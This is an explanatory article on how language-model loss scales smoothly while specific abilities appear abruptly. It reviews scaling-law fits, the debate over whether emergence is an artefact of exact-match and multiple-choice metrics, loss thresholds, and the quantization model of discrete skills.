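# Predicting which capabilities appear at which scale, and the limits of simple models of emergence

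## Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. As these networks are given more adjustable numbers, more text to learn from and more computing time, their average prediction error falls along a smooth curve that a short formula describes well. But scores on particular tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers or answering exam questions in history and law, can stay at the level of guessing across a series of increasingly large models and then rise steeply in the next one. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether anyone can predict which ability will appear at which size. The disagreement matters to developers because they have to prepare safeguards for a model before they know what it will be able to do.

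### What a training run consists of

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is called next-token prediction, and it makes up nearly all of pretraining, the long first phase of training.

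Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the true next token, measured on text held out from training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the true next tokens is about 13.5 per cent.

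Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. "Scale" means the size of a run, measured in parameters, tokens or compute.

Two training runs of the same scale still differ because the parameters start at random values and the training text arrives in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Havlík (2025) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, in which changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have as much effect as redrawing every weight at random. But large runs are too expensive to repeat, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in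 *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that published scaling curves usually show a single run at each size.

### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, so long as the other two are not the bottleneck. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. A pure power law heads for zero, which cannot be right for text, since nobody can predict every next word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a form with a floor, which has become the standard one:

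L(p, d) = e + a/p^i + b/d^k

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of finished training runs (e is not Euler's number here). The first term, e, is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term a/p^i is the loss added by having only p parameters, even with perfect training. The term b/d^k is the loss added by training on only d tokens. The exponents i and k set how quickly these two terms shrink as p and d grow.

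The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got a visibly better match. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed values added to the error. The corrected constants are e = 1.82, a = 482, i = 0.348, b = 2085 and k = 0.366. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two penalties are about 0.08 nats each and the predicted loss is 1.97. The floor makes up more than nine tenths of that loss, so the difference between a strong model and a perfect one is only the last few per cent.

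Compute alone does not determine the loss, because a developer can use the same budget to train a large network on little text or a small network on a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, on roughly the same compute.

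The formula fits well within the range of runs it was fitted to, but when *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on larger runs, its errors grew with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026) attributes much of this error to e, which the data constrain only weakly, so the other constants shift to compensate for mistakes in it. Forecasting an ability is much harder than forecasting loss, which changes slowly and in one direction.

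### Abilities that arrived late

The central claim of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is that developers can forecast a large model's loss but not its specific capabilities. Its clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Every version under 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 per cent.

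For networks of 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, the corrected formula gives losses of about 2.20, 2.10 and 2.01. The constants come from DeepMind's models and text, so these are not GPT-3's true losses, but the shape of the curve should carry over. Each increase in size lowers the loss by about a tenth of a nat, while addition accuracy rose from zero to 8 per cent with the first increase and to 80 per cent with the second.

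Ganguli and colleagues think smooth loss and sudden abilities are compatible, because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts and can change quickly while the whole changes slowly. Similarly, a day's weather is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and mastering it lowers the loss on that token by 5 nats. The average loss then drops by 0.00005 nats, too little to notice on a chart. They also warn that a harmful ability could appear in the same way, with no sign of it in smaller models.

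Later in 2022 the phenomenon got its usual name. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a chart of score against scale, the line stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above it. They collected dozens of cases from published results and listed the training compute at which many of them appeared. Four are enough to show the spread:

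| Ability | Training FLOP | First model clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | 5.0 × 10²³ | Gopher, 280 billion |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word keeps its meaning across two sentences | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 540 billion |

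These thresholds are rough. Each is the compute of the first model that passed, and the next model down in the same family was often far smaller. On TruthfulQA, for example, the next model below Gopher had 7.1 billion parameters and used about one fortieth of the compute, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between the two. The threshold for an ability can also differ between model families. Wei and colleagues count 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not, although both were larger and had used more compute. Better data or differences in architecture may explain this, but nobody has run the expensive experiment needed to find out.

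Word in Context also shows how easily people misread a failure. When GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it, GPT-3's developers suspected the network's design or training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the old design and scored above chance when it was scaled from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues also listed the solving of mathematical word problems by writing out intermediate steps, which began to improve results at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. By the time Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci surveyed the field in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had reached 96.4 per cent on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems. Much stronger models have followed, and it is now settled that language models can add. The 2022 cases are still useful because their outcomes are known, so anyone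 with a theory of emergence can check whether it would have predicted those thresholds correctly.

### Measuring the shape of a curve

Wei and colleagues sorted tasks partly by eye: two of them went through the 210 tasks of BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models, and labelled a task emergent when both agreed. The BIG-bench project itself had proposed something more mechanical, a pair of numbers that Zhao and colleagues later reused. Line up a task's scores from the smallest model to the largest and write down the steps between neighbours. Take the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. Then:

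linearity = overall change / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = overall change / √(median of the squared steps)

Linearity and breakthroughness both divide the overall change in score by the square root of an average squared step, but linearity uses the mean and breakthroughness uses the median. A single very large step raises the mean much more than the median. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The overall change is 85 and the steps are 5, 10 and 70. The median squared step is 100, and its root is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5. The root of the mean squared step is about 41, so linearity is about 2.1. If the scores had risen from 5 to 90 in three equal steps, both measures would have been exactly 3.

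A modest rise after a long flat stretch can produce an enormous breakthroughness value, because the denominator is close to zero when most of the steps are. The value also depends on how many model sizes were tested. The measure still identifies a real difference between tasks. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 6 breakthrough tasks with 12 linear ones and plotted their scores against perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Scores on the breakthrough tasks rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, or a loss of about 2.1 nats, while scores on the linear tasks improved gradually.

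### What there is to explain, and what there is to predict

An ability can be missing from a model's test score and still be detectable in other measurements. So Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities as missing in small models does not quite support their conclusion that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from such models. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the correct answers improved with scale even while test scores stayed near chance. But the improvement did not let them work out at what scale the scores would rise sharply.

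A reported jump in ability raises three separate questions. The first is whether the jump is real or would look gradual if the same models were scored another way. The second is what causes it, if it is real. The third is whether anyone could have predicted the scale at which it appears. Havlík similarly distinguishes how models acquire abilities from whether anyone can predict them. A real jump may be perfectly predictable, just as water freezes abruptly at a known temperature, and a gradual improvement may cross the level that matters in practice at a point nobody foresaw. On the first question, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others.

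Predicting an ability "beforehand" can mean predicting it at any of three stages. The most demanding forecast is made before any training, from the data and the network's design alone. Even the scaling law for loss can't provide this, because its constants are fitted to finished runs. The law does allow loss to be forecast from smaller models, by training a series of small networks, fitting a curve to their losses, and extrapolating to the large one. A forecast can also be made partway through a run. Kaplan and colleagues could roughly predict a run's later loss from the early part of its curve. A forecast from small models is available before the developer pays for the large run, whereas one made mid-run leaves only the choice between stopping and continuing.

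Researchers have proposed five explanations for the jumps. On the measurement account, pass-or-fail scoring makes steady improvement look sudden. According to the quantization model, networks learn indivisible pieces of knowledge in order of how often each is useful. The score on a test that depends on a single piece jumps when the network learns that piece, while the average loss looks smooth because many pieces are being learned at once. A third explanation, from research on the insides of networks, is that the machinery for a skill builds up gradually without affecting the loss or the test score. On the composition account, hard tasks need several skills together, and the number of usable combinations rises suddenly, much as a random network gains one giant connected part once its links are dense enough (percolation). The fifth explanation is chance. Near the threshold, some seeds learn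 the skill and others do not, and the share that do grows smoothly with scale, but a curve with one run per size jumps wherever the result changes from failure to success.

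## Jumps as an effect of measurement

The usual test of arithmetic gives a model one point if its whole answer is right and nothing otherwise. A model that gets four digits out of five right therefore scores no better than one that writes nonsense. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules of this kind produce many of the reported jumps. They were disputing the claim that abilities arrive sharply and at scales nobody can foresee. On their account, the networks improve steadily, but a researcher will see a jump if the metric is harsh, the test set is small or there are too few large models to compare.

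### The arithmetic of exact answers

Suppose the right answer to a question is L tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. (In the scaling law these letters stood for loss and parameters; here they stand for a length and a probability.) The whole answer is then right with probability p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For answers of ten tokens, the two measures come apart like this:

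| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token, in nats | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Most of the gain in the exact score comes after most of the expected mistakes are gone. Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five expected mistakes but adds only 11 percentage points to the score, while going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another one and a half and adds 49 points.

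The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right, p^L, equals exp(−L × loss per token). A model gets half its answers exactly right when its loss per token falls to 0.69/L, which is 0.69 nats for a one-token answer and 0.069 for a ten-token answer. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters. On a chart with model size on a logarithmic axis, the exact-match score then stays near zero for a long stretch and climbs steeply, even though the loss falls smoothly. The climb comes at larger model sizes when answers are longer.

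The same formula can be used to estimate per-digit accuracy from GPT-3's scores on three-digit sums. If each answer has four digits and each digit is one token, the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8 per cent implies that it got each digit right about 53 per cent of the time, and the largest model's 80 per cent implies about 95 per cent. All the models below 6 billion parameters scored under 1 per cent, which is compatible with any per-digit accuracy up to 32 per cent, while blind guessing gives 10 per cent. The large improvement in per-digit accuracy still needs explaining, but it could have started well before the exact-match score moved.

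Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false. How much this matters depends on how errors are distributed. If a model gets either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, the exact score equals p, so a p of 0.90 gives a score of 0.90 rather than 0.35. The measurement effect is strongest when errors are scattered at random over many answers.

Multiple-choice tests need a separate argument, because the answer is a single choice. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the right option its highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 in the probability of the right one changes the score from 0 to 1. The same rise would move the Brier score, a continuous alternative, only from 0.26 to 0.24. In the two-option case, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, so lower is better. But a benchmark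 score is an average over many questions, so it jumps only if many of them cross the halfway mark at about the same scale. If they cross at different scales, the average rises gradually.

### Small test sets

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is 0.1 per cent, roughly that of the first model in the table above, which gets half its tokens right, the probability of seeing no success on 100 test items is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. The smallest possible score above zero on 100 items is 1 per cent, so models with true rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per cent will most likely all score zero, although each succeeds ten times as often as the one before. A tester needs about 3,000 items to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

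Exact-match scoring makes this problem worse because p^L becomes tiny when p is low. The forecasting method PassUntil can measure very small success rates by sampling repeatedly, but this takes a lot of compute and works only where someone can check the answers.

Testing only a few model sizes adds to the effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so any rise in performance between those two sizes will look like a sudden jump at 175 billion.

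### Three tests of the account

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Scored by exact match, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. The jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with model size.

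They also generated more test questions and scored the answers by exact match again. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. This is the stronger half of the experiment, because it keeps the original metric and shows that accuracies measured as zero were actually above zero. The evidence for smoothness is weaker, since four points are too few to show much about the shape of a curve.

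For the second test, they surveyed BIG-bench, calculating the breakthroughness score described above for combinations of task, metric and model family. If abilities themselves jumped, the jumps should appear under all reasonable metrics. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Because a high score only suggests a jump, they repeated the analysis on a list of abilities that Jason Wei had labelled as emergent by hand. Jumps appeared there under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases.

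That concentration is suggestive, though it would mean less if most tasks used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, so jumps could have appeared under the other metrics. They also raise the possibility of coincidence, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give up to 88,000 combinations, and some will look like jumps by luck. When they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and re-scored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

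Nobody had reported sudden abilities in image models, so in the third test the researchers tried to create some by changing the metric. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff rose sharply at a particular network size. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single characters, but appeared to jump when they had to classify several in a row correctly to score a point. A convolutional network reading handwritten digits behaved the same way when it had to get up to five right at once.

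The image experiments prove that a metric alone can create a jump. They can't show that a metric caused any particular jump in a language model, and outside researchers couldn't check many of the famous cases because they had no access to PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla at the time. Two of the four thresholds in the previous section's table come from those models. In the paper's preprint, the three called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. By publication they had softened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that a sudden change in the underlying scaling law could explain others.

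The right metric also depends on what one wants to know. Someone who relies on a model for sums cares about the exact score, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Likewise, a long procedure may fail if any step fails. With 50 independent steps, raising the reliability of each step from 95 to 99 per cent raises the chance of finishing from 8 to 61 per cent. In such cases the jump in usefulness is real even though its cause is gradual. The measurement account is then better read as an explanation of the jump, and a hopeful one, because forecasters could track a gradual cause.

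### Probability on the wrong options

Whether forecasters can track it was the subject of a follow-up a year later. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, took five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how a model's probabilities turn into a score. The calculation has four stages:

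1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option, out of everything it could have written next.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Discard everything except the listed options, and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. Give the model a point if the right option now has the largest share.

At each stage, the researchers measured how closely the number for each question tracked training compute across the models of a family. Their main example is ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. At stage 1, about 90 per cent of its questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Stage 2 does not change rank correlations. After stage 3, only 40 per cent of the questions were above 0.75, and after stage 4 even fewer were. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. The expected order of the stages held in at least 82 to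 90 per cent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, depending on the type of correlation.

Performance becomes hard to predict at stage 3 because that is where the probabilities of the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If all of it goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that loss is not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

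Scale doesn't reliably lower the probability of the wrong options, either. In the models that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together with compute. This may be because a larger model is better at recognising what sort of phrase could follow the question, and a plausible wrong option is that sort of phrase. If the right option goes from 0.01 to 0.02 while a wrong one goes from 0.005 to 0.03, the loss on the right answer improves, but the model switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one. In the models examined, for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

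Averaging over many questions doesn't restore predictability. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change whether a question is marked correct, depending on whether either option was close in probability to the right one, so these shifts don't cancel out as ordinary noise would. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it can bear little relation to compute even though it is continuous. This corrects the 2023 argument that replacing the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score would bring back predictable improvement.

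It also helps to explain why Wei and colleagues could not forecast the jumps on their six BIG-bench tasks from the probability of the correct answer without the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate scaling trend to the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

### Thresholds that survive a continuous metric

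In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found cases where continuous scoring did not remove the jump, so the dispute remains open. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with tests about every 43 billion tokens. The team plotted scores on twelve benchmarks against pretraining loss rather than size or compute.

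Models of different sizes had about the same score when they had the same loss, so on most tasks readers could not tell from the chart which point belonged to which model. Scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, improved from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the mathematical word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Three of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent also showed a turning point.

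Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. The Brier score improved somewhat before the models reached it, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement does not support the measurement account because it has nothing to do with the questions. Suppose each letter is correct equally often on a four-option test. A model that always answers A with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, if the squared errors are summed over all the options. A model that always gives each letter a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about any question. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models did not achieve one until their loss was below the threshold.

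They make the same complaint about the re-scored LaMDA tasks from 2023. Assuming the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options, as the values suggest, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. If the assumption is right, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less confidently wrong, and the ability still appears only at the top of the range. Havlík makes the point more generally in his account of the debate, noting that a continuous curve can still contain a jump that matters if it passes from below the chance baseline to above it.

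These results weaken the measurement account considerably on MMLU and C-Eval. They weaken it less on the word problems, because Du and colleagues report only exact answers for those, and a p^L effect could still be at work. Past the threshold, scores rise gradually as the loss falls rather than jumping. The results therefore support the part of the original claim about unpredictability more than the part about sharpness, because a forecaster can't extrapolate a later rise from a flat line, even if that rise is gradual.

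Du and colleagues propose to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. Combined with a scaling law, a known threshold does yield a model size. For a fixed amount of training text they write the loss as a floor plus (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting this equal to the threshold loss and solving for N gives

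N = N₀ × (threshold − floor)^(−1/α)

With α near 0.35, the exponent in the corrected scaling law, a 10 per cent error in the gap between threshold and floor changes the answer by about a third. A forecast that accurate would be useful, but it requires knowing the threshold, and Du and colleagues found theirs by training models that had already passed it. Their figure of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* reported that performance on its breakthrough tasks rose near a loss of 2.1 nats, but for the same reason the two numbers may be close by coincidence.

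Other researchers have also reported sudden changes under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes simultaneous breaks in several such measures, including the average word length and vocabulary of a small model's output. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous error score and still found that runs of the same design fell into separate clusters.

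### Partial credit and the wrong skill

Another objection to smooth metrics is that they can score two wrong answers equally even when one is much closer to correct. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) considers the sum 10 + 11 = 21 and two wrong answers, 22 and 11. Its version of token edit distance averages the differences between corresponding digits, which gives each wrong answer 0.5 (the paper states the value as 1, which is the result of counting wrong tokens, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did). The two answers tie under either method, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. Both methods ignore place value, which is central to addition, and Lubana and colleagues doubt that a curve drawn with such a metric shows how close a model is to being able to add.

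A continuous metric that respects place value, such as the numerical size of the error, addresses the example but not the underlying concern that partial-credit scores can improve steadily in models that can't add. A model that has learned only to estimate will get the leading digits right and have small numerical errors. A model that has learned only to add the final digits of the two numbers will earn credit for the last digit of every sum without knowing how to carry. If carrying is the difficult part and the model learns it late, the exact score might better show when the model learned to add, and the smooth curve might reflect the easier skills around it.

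A jump that vanishes under one continuous metric may have been an artefact, or the metric may have measured something else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining several checks: using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples, and looking for quantities inside the network that change before the score does. Worked examples can supply part of the skill, so tests with and without them may measure different abilities.

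### Forecasting with a smooth metric

To forecast a capability using the measurement account, a developer has to choose a smooth metric beforehand, measure it on small models, extend its curve to the planned scale, and convert the result back into the score that matters in practice. Choosing the metric after the results are in doesn't help predict the next model, because with 39 metrics to choose from, someone can nearly always find one that makes a given jump look smooth, or one that makes smooth progress look like a jump.

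Converting per-token accuracy into a task score magnifies forecasting errors. When the score is p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer, a small percentage error in p becomes a percentage error about L times as large in the score. If a developer forecasts p as 0.90 and it turns out to be 0.92, the predicted score on ten-token answers is 35 per cent and the actual score is 43, which is tolerable. On hundred-token answers, if the forecast is 0.98 and the true value is 0.99, the predicted score is 13 per cent and the actual score is 37. Long tasks, where the jumps are steepest, therefore need the most exact extrapolation. On multiple-choice tests, the conversion also requires a forecast of the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

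Neither of the two Schaeffer papers tested this procedure. The 2023 experiments re-scored existing models, and the 2024 correlations used results from whole model families, including the large models. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues acknowledge that they did no backtesting, which would mean forecasting the largest models' scores from those of the smaller ones and comparing the forecasts with the actual scores.

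## Discrete skills learned in order of frequency

The measurement account explains why test scores can jump even if networks improve smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues instead assume that networks learn in jumps, and explain why the loss is still smooth. Their model divides knowledge into indivisible pieces called quanta, after the packets of energy in Max Planck's physics. A quantum might be a single fact or a simple procedure. If the model is right, someone who knew how often each quantum was useful could predict the order in which abilities appear.

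### From skill frequencies to a power law

The model consists of three hypotheses:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a countable set of quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. A larger training run gets further down the same list.
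3. The frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law.

Number the quanta k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with the most common. The share of tokens that call for quantum k is

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant that sets how fast the frequencies fall. The denominator ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, and it makes the shares add up to one. In the simplest version, each token depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, like a trait that depends on one gene. A token has loss b before the network learns its quantum and a lower loss, a, afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

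Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The second form follows because all the shares add up to one. An integral approximates the remaining sum well: the area under k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α. This gives

Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The loss therefore approaches a floor, a, as a power law in the number of quanta learned. Giving every quantum the same a and b is unrealistic, but other choices give similar results. For example, if the loss from missing a quantum is higher for rarer quanta, the formula has an extra logarithmic factor, but the curve is still close to a power law.

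To relate the number of quanta learned to the size of a training run, Michaud and colleagues make two more assumptions. They first assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, so a network with N parameters has room for N/C quanta, and its loss above the floor falls as N^−α. They also assume that a network needs at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D × pₖ examples of quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn, n, satisfies D × pₙ = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent is the same for training steps if the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/pₖ.

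Michaud and colleagues measured α = 0.083 on a family of language models. At that value, a skill ten times rarer than another is 10^(1/1.083), or about 8.4, times further down the frequency ranking, so learning it takes about 8.4 times the parameters. It also takes 10 times the data, because examples of the skill are ten times rarer. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 84 times the compute. A network that had learned the million most common skills would still lack the one it needed on about 30 per cent of tokens, and halving the loss above the floor would take roughly 4,200 times as many skills.

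The parameter figure depends on how one fits the loss curve. The exponent of 0.083 comes from a plain power law. With the exponent of 0.348 from the corrected Chinchilla formula, which includes a floor on the loss, the rarer skill would need only about 5.5 times the parameters. It would need 10 times the data in either case.

### Five hundred parities

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data designed to satisfy the hypotheses. In the sparse parity problem, a network receives a string of bits and has to classify the sum of a few of them as odd or even, without any indication of which few. Their multitask version has 500 such subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on to indicate the subtask, followed by 100 random task bits. Each subtask uses its own subset of three task bits. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about a third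 of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000, or roughly one example in each training batch of 20,000.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and separately varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. But on any one subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped to nearly zero, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. (Research on hidden progress addresses why a network learns even a single parity abruptly.) The results were noisier for parameters than for data. The researchers suspect that a network's random starting weights influence which subtasks it learns, and their data experiments all used the same seed.

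The experiment shows that a smooth loss curve can be the average of hundreds of sudden changes. The model's predicted exponents were less accurate, even though the data was designed to match the theory. For training steps, the model predicts an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. One reason is that learning time grew as pₖ^−0.81 rather than pₖ^−1, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as many steps instead of 10. This alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The data exponent was also higher than predicted when α was small, probably because the researchers stopped training at the lowest average test loss, before the networks had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they also counted the subtasks learned after that point, the total grew with data about as predicted.

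### Token by token in real language models

Natural text doesn't come with labelled subtasks, so Michaud and colleagues studied individual tokens. They used the Pythia family of models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens from a public collection called The Pile. The models they tested had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. They recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million held-out tokens.

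For the six smaller models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The 6.4-billion-parameter model did not fit the trend, and the researchers left it out of the calculation.

In the Pythia models, token losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they added little to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. If every token depended on one quantum, and all quanta had the same a and b, the losses would instead form two clusters, one for learned quanta and one for the rest.

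The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a single model size, as the theory predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this larger group as polygenic, meaning that each token depends on many quanta that the models learn at different scales. This interpretation keeps the hypotheses intact but makes them much harder to refute, because enough small steps can imitate any smooth curve. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The sharp drops are also weaker evidence than they look, because there was only one run at each size. A drop could be a chance difference between runs, and averaging over several seeds might smooth it out.

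In this model, polygenic tasks explain why some test scores rise gradually while others jump. A score rises gradually if the test requires quanta scattered along the list, and jumps if it requires only one quantum or several that are close together. Predicting a jump this way would require knowing where the test's quanta are on the list.

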